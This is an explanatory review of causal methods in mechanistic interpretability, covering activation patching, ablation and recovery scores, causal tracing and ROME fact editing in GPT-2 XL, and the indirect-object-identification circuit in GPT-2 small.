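# Finding and validating causal mechanisms inside large language models

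## What it means to find a causal mechanism in a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computation inside it. Today it mainly studies large language models, networks that predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the predictions are good. Nobody writes the rules the model follows, and its makers cannot understand them by reading the weights.

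Given the opening "The keys to the cabinet", a competent language model continues with "are" rather than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. To do this, it has to carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position where it predicts the verb. A *mechanism* is the computation by which a model produces a behaviour like this one. Calling the mechanism causal means that changing it also changes the behaviour. Researchers therefore look for mechanisms by altering an internal state, letting the model finish and comparing the outputs. Language models are convenient to study this way because every internal number can be read and anyone with the weights can repeat a run. The difficulty is inferring, from the effect of a change, how the model produces the behaviour.

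### The transformer as a graph

Almost all current language models are transformers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, describe the design as a stack of layers around one shared channel. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does two things:

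state after attention = state before + outputs of the attention heads

state after the layer = state after attention + output of the MLP block

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, then adds in a transformed copy of the information at the heavily weighted ones. Separate matrices determine the weights and what is copied. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own fixed vector in proportion to the response. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

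Because the blocks only add to the stream, its value at any point is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier components, so it is natural to draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the *components* (attention heads and MLP blocks), and an edge runs from each component to every later one whose input includes its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears very often in this literature, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. A *circuit* is a subset of these nodes and edges proposed as responsible for a behaviour.

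The graph is also a causal model in the formal sense. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that the prompt is the only external input and the network itself has no randomness, so the prompt and the intervention together determine every later value.

### Information that is present and information that is used

The obvious way to study an *activation*, the value a component takes on a particular input, is to test what can be predicted from it. For example, researchers can record a layer's activations on a few thousand sentences and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to tell singular subjects from plural ones. A score of 95% shows that the probe can usually predict grammatical number from those activations, but it does not by itself establish that the model represents number at that layer.

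*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from part-of-speech tagging that shows why this fails. Linear probes on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, identify parts of speech with over 97% accuracy. But John Hewitt and Percy Liang found in 2019 that probes of similar capacity also do well on random labels. Yanai Elazar and colleagues then removed the information that the part-of-speech probes relied on, and BERT predicted words almost as well as before. A classifier could extract the information, but BERT seems to have made little use of it.

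In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and colleagues (2025) fed 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained BERT with random weights, and a simple probe could still predict sentiment better than chance. The random network has no mechanism for sentiment, but it passes along traces of the input words, which a classifier can use. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently meaningful activity.

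Probing a trained model leaves the same ambiguity. A layer that carries the word "keys" forward for some other purpose also carries its grammatical number, so a probe can find the number there even if the model doesn't use it to choose the verb form. Only changing the activation can show whether the verb form depends on that information.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* is the standard way to make the change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which works as follows for the cabinet sentence.

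1. Clean run. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save its activations. Record the *logit difference*, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
2. Counterfactual run. Do the same with "The key to the cabinet", a second prompt that differs in one relevant respect.
3. Patched run. Run the model on one of the two prompts again, but at one chosen component overwrite the activation with the value saved from the other prompt. Everything downstream recomputes. Record the logit difference once more.

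Then repeat the third step for every component of interest.

The patch can go in either direction. In what Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, we put a component's clean activations into the counterfactual run. If this restores the plural verb, the component is sufficient. Noising tests whether the component is necessary, by putting its counterfactual activations into the clean run and checking whether the model stops producing the plural verb.

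Testing whether a component is sufficient, by restoring it, can produce a different result from testing whether it is necessary, by breaking it. Two toy circuits show why. In an AND circuit, a late component C produces "are" only when both A and B deliver the plural signal. Breaking either one ruins the output, but restoring only one has no effect because the other still has its counterfactual value. A researcher who runs only the sufficiency test will therefore miss A and B. In an OR circuit, C needs the signal from only one of them. Restoring either is enough to produce "are", but breaking either has no effect because the other still delivers the signal, so a researcher who runs only the necessity test will miss them.

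OR circuits are common in practice. Some heads do little until another head fails and then replace part of its effect, which is one form of *self-repair*. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost effect, so removing the original head revealed only about 30% of its normal contribution.

Patching has two other limitations. First, a late component's clean activation already reflects clean inputs from everything upstream, so patching it can restore the output even if earlier components did the important computation. For example, patching the whole final state of the residual stream restores the clean output perfectly but reveals nothing about the mechanism. Second, patching only detects components that behave differently on the two prompts. A head that represents "a verb comes next" behaves the same for "key" and "keys", so patching won't detect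 it, however important it is.

### Ablation

*Ablating* a component means removing its contribution, usually in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset. Resampling ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input, which is the same operation as noising.

The choice matters because later components developed around the values that earlier ones normally produce, and zero has no special status among those values. If a head always adds roughly the same large vector, zeroing it puts the model in an *off-distribution state*, which no ordinary input would produce, and the output may collapse for that reason alone. The documentation for *reward-lens*, a 2026 software library, describes zero ablation as off-distribution by construction and suggests it for cases where no contrasting prompt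 exists. Using the mean is a milder change, but the average of many activations may not resemble any of them. A resampled value is one the component does produce on some input, even if its combination with the rest of the run is new.

The methods also remove different information. Zeroing a head removes everything it does, including any contribution related to the sentence being in English. Resampling replaces the head's output with its output on "The key to the cabinet", which removes only what distinguishes plural from singular. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer resampling for this reason.

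### The recovery score

Raw logit differences are hard to compare across prompts, so researchers rescale them:

recovery = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

A score of 1 means the patch restored the whole clean preference, and 0 means it changed nothing. In an invented example, the logit difference is +3 on the clean run and −2 on the counterfactual run. Patching one head's clean output into the counterfactual run raises the difference to +1, so the recovery is (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5, or 0.6. Patching another head lowers the difference to −3, for a recovery of −0.2. The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which applies the same formula to a model that reads images, does not clip it.

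The head that scored 0.6 can also be patched the other way, by putting its counterfactual output into the clean run. If the difference drops only from +3 to +2.5, the same formula shows that 0.9 of the preference survives. The head can then restore 60% of the behaviour, but replacing its output removes only 10%, as one would expect if other components also carry the grammatical number of "keys".

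Logit differences are useful because the effect of a component that raises the logits of "are" and "is" equally cancels out, and a contribution of +1 counts as +1 regardless of the other contributions. Probabilities don't add up this way. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The choice of metric can change a finding. When Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL for *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the last token of the subject stood out by a factor of 4.33 in probability but only 1.22 in logit difference, with the same prompts and patches.

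The logit difference can also mislead. If a patch damages the model so that it no longer favours either verb, the difference moves from −2 to 0 and the recovery is 0.4, even though the patch has restored no agreement. Looking at the two logits separately reveals this problem.

### From one component to a circuit

The same formula extends to a whole circuit. Run the model on the clean prompt, ablate every component *outside* the proposed circuit, and put the resulting logit difference where the patched one stood:

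faithfulness = (circuit − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

If the heads in the circuit alone produce +2.5, the faithfulness is 4.5/5, or 0.9. Keeping every component gives 1. Resampling all of them, including the embeddings, reproduces the counterfactual run and gives 0. With zero or mean ablation, the baseline comes from the fully ablated model instead.

How good a score like this is depends partly on the size of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. Some heads work against the correct answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can score above 1 even though it omits part of the mechanism. Separate tests are needed to check whether the circuit contains every relevant component (completeness) and no unnecessary ones (minimality). A quite different set of components might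 also score just as well.

It would save a great deal of work if single-component measurements simply added up to the circuit. Do they? Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why one-at-a-time patching cannot settle it. Summarise the outputs of two connected heads by numbers a and b, where b normally follows a along a straight line, b = ma + c. Patching the first head moves the model along that line. Patching the second leaves a at its clean value a₀. Now take any hypothesis about how the heads affect the output and add a multiple of

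(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The extra term is zero in every state that either patch reaches, so both hypotheses fit all the single-patch data perfectly. Their predictions differ when the two heads change together. A cubic hypothesis about two heads has ten coefficients, and single patches on such straight-line connections determine seven combinations of them. With five heads, they determine 16 combinations of 56 coefficients.

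That is an idealised case. The blindness was never total in 185 recorded runs from three real models, but in 171 of them joint patching would have made such an interaction more than ten times as visible (in mean square). The remedy is to run the missing combinations. Kadu and colleagues studied one pair of head types in GPT-2 small, forcing the downstream head's output to chosen values. They found that changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size, so the two effects were nearly additive. In the worst state of a typical run, the figure was 17.4%. They class the result as exploratory because a planned comparison with control heads was unresolved.

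### Pearl's ladder and what patching licenses

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style account, says patching allows "definitive causal claims", but there are different kinds of causal claims. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of the modern theory of causation, sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions like what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease, and doing covers questions like whether aspirin will cure a headache. Imagining covers questions like whether yesterday's headache would have gone away without the aspirin, which we can't observe because the aspirin was taken.

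Joshi and colleagues apply this ladder to interpretability and hold that evidence from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. Subject-verb agreement fits their scheme well.

On the rung of *association*, a probe can distinguish singular from plural subjects at layer 8. This shows that grammatical number is decodable there, but not that the model represents number at that layer, let alone that the layer computes it.

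On the rung of *intervention*, swapping a head's output between singular and plural prompts changes the verb, on average, over the sentences tested. This shows that intervening on the head changes agreement under these conditions, but not that the head is the agreement mechanism or that the effect holds for other kinds of sentence.

A claim on the *counterfactual* rung is about a single run, for example, that the model wrote "are" but would have written "is" if a specific activation had been different.

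Patching reaches the intervention rung of the causal ladder. Heimersheim and Nanda use "necessary" for whatever noising shows, while Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a specific input, which an average effect cannot establish. The practical disagreement is small, since Joshi and colleagues also recommend patching in both directions as a step towards closing the gap between interventional and counterfactual evidence.

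Their more contentious view is that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision (roughly, data in which the relevant factors vary in known ways). Unlike yesterday's headache, a language model's run can be repeated on the same prompt with an activation changed. But Pearl's recipe for counterfactuals has three steps. *Abduction* infers from the observed run the background factors that produced it, *action* changes the variable of interest, and *prediction* works out the consequences with those background factors held fixed. They argue that patching performs the action but lacks the structural model that the other two steps require.

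For claims about raw activations, this objection looks too strict. The background is the prompt, which the experimenter knows, and the weights stay fixed. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) maintains that one can carry out all three steps in a network by changing the input and propagating it through. The objection has more force for claims about concepts. The phrase "had the model taken the subject to be singular" doesn't refer to any of the network's variables. "Singular" is a human label for some pattern spread over them, and patching one head may shift part of that pattern, leave other copies of it unchanged and disturb something unrelated. Rerunning the model can't show which of these ought to change together, because that depends on how the label maps onto the activations. Joshi and colleagues themselves list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide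 in transformers.

They also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the rung of each method with the rung of the language used to describe its results. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording that could be read as claiming more than the method supports. Typically, a paper called a patching result "the circuit" or said that a head "performs" the task. Abstracts were no worse than the body of the papers.

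The figure is uncertain. Language models did the annotation under human oversight, and when seven models repeated it, their individual rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Recoding claims that rested only on conventional phrasing lowered the figure to 47%. The coding rules also place "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, while the paper's own checklist places it under association. Joshi and colleagues state that the study measures wording and is not evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

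Lin and Liu (2026) make a related complaint in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, arguing that papers often report a good validation score instead of stating their assumptions. Patching assumes, among other things, that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways and that the patch does not activate a dormant one. None of the ten papers they audited had a section stating such assumptions. An audit of 30 papers gave consistent results, but its coders worked from titles and abstracts, so it shows little about what the rest of each paper says.

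### Four things a validation can show

A paper that reports a "validated" mechanism may mean any of four things, and they need different evidence.

Finding a causal mechanism may mean showing that a particular site affects the model's behavior, as when patching an attention head breaks or restores grammatical agreement. One well-chosen patching experiment can show this for the prompts it used.

Finding a causal mechanism may mean finding a set of sites that is sufficient for a behavior. If we keep these heads and ablate the rest, the model still writes "are". A faithfulness of 0.9 supports this claim but doesn't show what the heads compute. The score would be the same whether they pass along the subject's grammatical number or the whole noun, from which the model works out the number later.

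A stronger claim is that the model implements a specific algorithm, such as "store the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural), ignore later nouns, and look up the number at the verb". To test this, researchers hypothesize which part of the network stores the number, replace that part's value with the value it had on another sentence, and check whether the output changes exactly as the algorithm requires. These swaps are called interchange interventions.

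Finally, the explanation may predict something nobody has checked. Suppose the proposed algorithm were instead "copy the number of the first noun". It would predict the model's behavior on "The keys to the cabinet" and its singular version as well as the correct algorithm does, since the first noun is the subject in both. But it also predicts that the model will continue "Near the cabinets, the key" with "are", which can be tested by running the model once.

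## Factual recall in GPT-2 XL: does finding the site tell you where to edit?

If patching shows that a component matters for an answer, changing the weights there should be a good way to change the answer. Researchers tested this on simple facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in, mostly using GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers). They took their method from an earlier study of gender bias.

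### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Causal mediation analysis* splits the effect of a cause by the route it takes. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, which is the *mediator*. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to language models by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators between the prompt and the prediction.

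One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". They measured bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which came to 3.1% / 22.4%, or 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 31.5% / 2.4%, or 13.1. They defined three effects of changing the word:

- The *total effect* is the proportional change in the ratio when the whole model recomputes. Here it is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
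- The *direct effect* is the change when the word becomes "man" but the mediator keeps the value it had on "nurse".
- The *indirect effect* is the change when the word stays "nurse" but the mediator takes the value it would have had on "man".

Activation patching measures the indirect effect. If patching a group of neurons raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28 (an invented figure), their indirect effect would be 0.28 / 0.14 − 1, or 1.

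The total effect in GPT-2 small averaged about 112 over 2,873 such prompts. It was 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training. To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and changed "she" to "he". Patching 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. The effect of patching all the heads together differed from the sum of their separate effects by at most 11.3%.

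The neurons with the largest effects, by contrast, were mostly in the word embedding and the first layer. This is not very surprising, because patching the entire embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word.

### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues adapted this analysis to facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) and called the result *causal tracing*. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in downtown" and "Seattle". Causal tracing uses the same three runs as activation patching, but with noise instead of a counterfactual prompt.

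1. Clean run. Give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown", save every hidden state, and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Corrupted run. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Restored run. Keep the noise, but at one token and one layer put back the state saved from the clean run, and see how much of the probability returns.

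Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where restoring a clean state can recover the answer. In mediation analysis, the drop from the clean run to the corrupted run is called the total effect, and the recovery is the indirect effect of the restored state.

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the states had the strongest effects at two sites: the last token of the prompt in the upper layers and the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising, since the model makes its prediction there. For the Space Needle, the last subject token is "le", because the tokenizer splits "Needle" in two. Restoring the single state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss.

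A hidden state contains the output of every earlier layer, so restoring one does not show which components produced the effect. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. When they restored a clean state but kept the MLP outputs at that token corrupted, states from the lowest layers lost their effect, so those states had been acting through the MLPs above them. From these results, they proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall properties of the subject as the model reads the end of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers copies this information to the position where the model answers.

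Causal tracing is less precise than the layer numbers suggest. Restoring one MLP layer has little effect, so researchers usually restore a window of neighbouring layers (often five or ten) and assign the result to the middle one. The noise can also put the model in an off-distribution state. Finally, these effects are measured in probabilities, and Zhang and Nanda found that the subject's last token stands out much more in probabilities than in logit differences.

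### The ROME edit

To test the mechanism, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite facts at the site they had found. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes a single weight matrix W, which turns one MLP block's internal activity into its output. They treated W as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. Given a key k that identifies a subject, W returns a value v = Wk that carries the model's stored information about that subject.

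To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the key, k\*, by averaging the block's internal activity at the subject's last token over a number of texts that end with "Space Needle". It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains the same kind of thing. Finally it updates the matrix:

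new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

This works because multiplying both sides by k\* turns the fraction into v\* − Wk\*, and adding that to the old value, Wk\*, gives v\*. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text (a sample of Wikipedia), and including it minimises the disturbance to other stored pairs.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built of false statements to insert. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable than the inserted one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a layer did about as well on the edited prompt, but its score on similar subjects fell to 40.4%. When they changed Pierre Curie's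 field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it still gave the physicist Robert Millikan the same field as before.

They also made the edit at different tokens and layers. On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best around layer 18, close to the site that tracing had found. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

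Harder tests have since shown that the edits are narrower than these scores suggest. Meng and colleagues noted that an edit works in one direction only, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output about Seattle's landmark. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that ROME scores much lower when the test reverses the relation or uses a synonym. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a 2025 benchmark called QAEdit showed that success can also decline with natural questions, free-form answers, or many edits in sequence.

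### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Tracing and editing results agreed when averaged across facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should also predict which layer is good to edit for that particular fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, already recalled correctly. For many of these facts, tracing effects peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

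For each fact, they took two measurements at each of nine layers. The first, the tracing effect, was the recovery score for restoring a window of five MLP layers, calculated with probabilities instead of logit differences and with the noisy run as the baseline. The second, the rewrite score, was how much a ROME edit raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

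At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions on rewrite score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points once the layer was known.

Some of this was nearly inevitable, because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The 94.7% attributed to the layer is probably due mostly to the poor results at layer 28.

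Their follow-up experiments are more informative for this reason. Perhaps tracing would be a better guide to some other kind of edit, so Hase and colleagues tried four. Using prompts such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", they

- trained the model to give whatever answer it had given when the subject was noisy,
- lowered the probability of "Spain",
- raised the probability of "Spain", or
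- trained the model to answer "Spain" even with noise on the subject, which closely imitates tracing.

They made both these edits and the original kind with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. On average across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit imitated tracing, but even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace. The basic result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with other measures of success, and when they located facts by zeroing states instead of restoring them.

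### Did localisation fail, or was editing the wrong test?

One reading is that tracing failed its test, because a method that finds where a fact is stored should help someone replace that fact, and tracing didn't. Other results also cast doubt on tracing. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris through GPT-2 XL and got layers 16, 12 and 20. These are single examples from a paper that presents a software tool, but the location of a stored fact should not change by eight layers when someone rephrases the question. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* also reports that many factual traces do not show the separate early and late sites.

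Hase and colleagues favour the other reading, in which tracing shows where the model's states carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the model's output. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer may override what several others have written. If so, a successful edit at one layer does not show that the fact was stored there. They write that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture, but only for the middle layers, whereas ROME turned out to work at almost every layer.

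In a case study by Benz and colleagues, a ROME edit appeared to override the original fact rather than replace it. They converted the residual stream into token scores at each layer to see when an answer emerged. For "Elon Musk was born in", the unedited GPT-2 XL showed its first sign of South Africa at layer 39, and "South" became the top token at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. If the edit had only replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

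This reading explains the results better, I would say the evidence suggests, but it has a cost for the original claim.

If an edit can succeed at a layer that does not store the fact, ROME's success at the traced layers is not evidence that those layers store it.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make this point with a different behaviour, truthfulness, in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and adding a fixed vector to the outputs of those heads made its answers more truthful. The same procedure on 16 random heads did much less. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five worked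 equally well alone. The chosen heads' original advantage had come largely from a weak editing method. A behaviour such as truthfulness may be easier to steer from anywhere in the model than a single fact is, but in both cases, a successful edit at one site doesn't show that the behaviour or fact is located there.

### What would make editing a better test?

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) still used editing as a test but applied stricter criteria. An edit at the source of a fact should hold when the question is put in another format, and it should be hard to undo. They compared sites found by causal tracing with MLP layers that seemed to retrieve the fact. For facts about athletes' sports, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy at predicting the sport rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only the selected components in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

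When they changed the sports of individual athletes and asked multiple-choice questions about them, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40% more often than models edited at other sites. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at traced sites recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. But when they changed every athlete in one sport to golf, edits at most sites worked about equally well.

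Their explanation is that tracing scores components by their effect on the output, so it tends to pick out those that extract an answer from information already present. Editing those components can block one way of expressing the fact while leaving the model able to express it in other ways. On this account, localisation can help researchers decide where to edit if they first work out what each component does.

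### Choosing where to edit in 2025 and 2026

The early site appears in newer models, but not consistently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking early MLP layers sharply reduces factual recall in most GPT models, while in most models of Alibaba's Qwen family, recall depends mainly on early attention layers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the MLP site in Qwen2.5-7B too, with attention contributing less. They also found it in models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The layers where edits worked best partly overlapped with the traced site, so they chose which layers to edit by testing them.

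Trying every layer is slow. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at each layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B and found that one fixed layer per model usually worked nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. That fixed layer depended much more on the model than on the dataset. This fits the earlier finding that how well an edit works depends a great deal on the choice of layer and hardly at all on the tracing result for an individual fact.

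To find a good layer with little compute, the researchers calculated how a small change to each layer's weights would affect the old answer and the new one, then picked the layer where these two gradients were most closely aligned. The comparison below uses a set of biographies, the hardest dataset for GPT-2 XL, and scores each option by the accuracy of the edited answer with an improved version of ROME.

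| How the layer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact, found by trying them all | 0.89 |
| Best single layer for the whole dataset | 0.83 |
| Gradient method | 0.75 |
| Causal tracing | 0.69 |

The gap was smaller elsewhere. Across editing methods and datasets in GPT-2 XL, the gradient method's overall score was on average 1.94% higher than tracing's. Tracing still beat picking a layer at random, so Datta and colleagues consider it somewhat useful as a rough guide to a model, and some researchers still use it that way. For example, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced formulas and verbal descriptions of rules to layers 2–4 of GPT-J and specific instances of the rules to layers 13–15, and used this difference to choose which layers to edit for each.

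None of these comparisons can establish whether a method finds the weights that hold a fact, because nobody knows which weights those are. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting facts in known weights. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented personal details, such as email addresses, and allowed each group of details to change only a preselected 5% of the eligible weights. They then used existing methods to remove some of the details and checked which weights changed. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing method scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model, and AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, did no better.

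This is a harsh test for methods descended from ROME. Boglioni and colleagues scattered the chosen weights at random through the network. Every eligible layer held about the same proportion of these weights, so no method could gain by picking the right layer. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether tracing finds the layers where ordinary training stores facts.

When given the true locations, a simple removal method scored 0.915 and erased the email addresses about as well as the best existing method, with less damage to the model's general abilities. The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on other personal details and prompted them repeatedly. The model edited at the true locations revealed the fewest erased addresses, though the best existing method limited recovery of phone and licence numbers equally well. Since facts may not be so neatly confined in an ordinary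 model, Boglioni and colleagues suggest restricting sensitive material to known weights during training, which would remove the need to find it afterwards.

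## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small: a circuit built by hand and its retests

An edit at one site can't show how information travels from the prompt to the answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to trace the whole route for one small piece of grammar in GPT-2 small. They described a circuit of 26 attention heads and gave each group of heads a role. Its accuracy matters because researchers later used it as a reference answer for programs that search for circuits automatically.

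### The task

After the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to get this right is to list the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-2 small does something similar, and with which components.

The prompts came from 15 sentence templates filled in with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

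The counterfactual prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave an apple to". Because no name repeats, there is no single correct answer.

### Path patching

An ordinary activation patch changes everything downstream of the patched head. It can show that the head matters, but not which later components used its output. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to isolate one connection, from a sender head to a receiver:

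1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the three-name prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the three-name prompt. Hold every other attention head at its original output, let the MLP blocks recompute, and record the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original prompt a last time, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Everything after the receiver recomputes.

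If the logit difference falls, the receiver was using something from the sender. The other heads stay frozen in step 2, so the measurement excludes any influence that passes through another head on the way.

The receiver can be the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, or one of an attention head's three inputs. A head compares a *query* at the current position with a *key* at each position so far, and how well they match determines how much the head attends to each token. The *value* at a position determines what the head copies from there. Patching these inputs separately shows whether a sender affects where a head attends or what it copies.

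### Working backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the output and looked for heads that affect it directly. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero) at the final "to" caused large drops in the logit difference. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the correct name.

The researchers tested whether these heads copy whatever name they attend to. They took the model's early internal state at a name, applied each head's copying matrix and converted the result into token scores. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads Name Mover Heads.

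Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues speculate that these Negative Name Mover Heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the training loss when a prediction is wrong.

To find out why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", the researchers used path patching into the Name Movers' queries, which pointed to heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so the researchers named the four heads S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject). At the final "to", these heads give about half of their attention to the second "John".

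They carry two kinds of information: which name to avoid, and the position of its first occurrence. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Normally the logit difference was 3.55. With the right name but the position reversed, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". With the right position but a random name, it was still 2.45. Reversing both gave −3.16. A simple sum fits these results with an average error of 7% of the normal difference:

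logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 when the information is original and −1 when it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 when the name is random. The model rules out "John" mostly by where the name first appeared.

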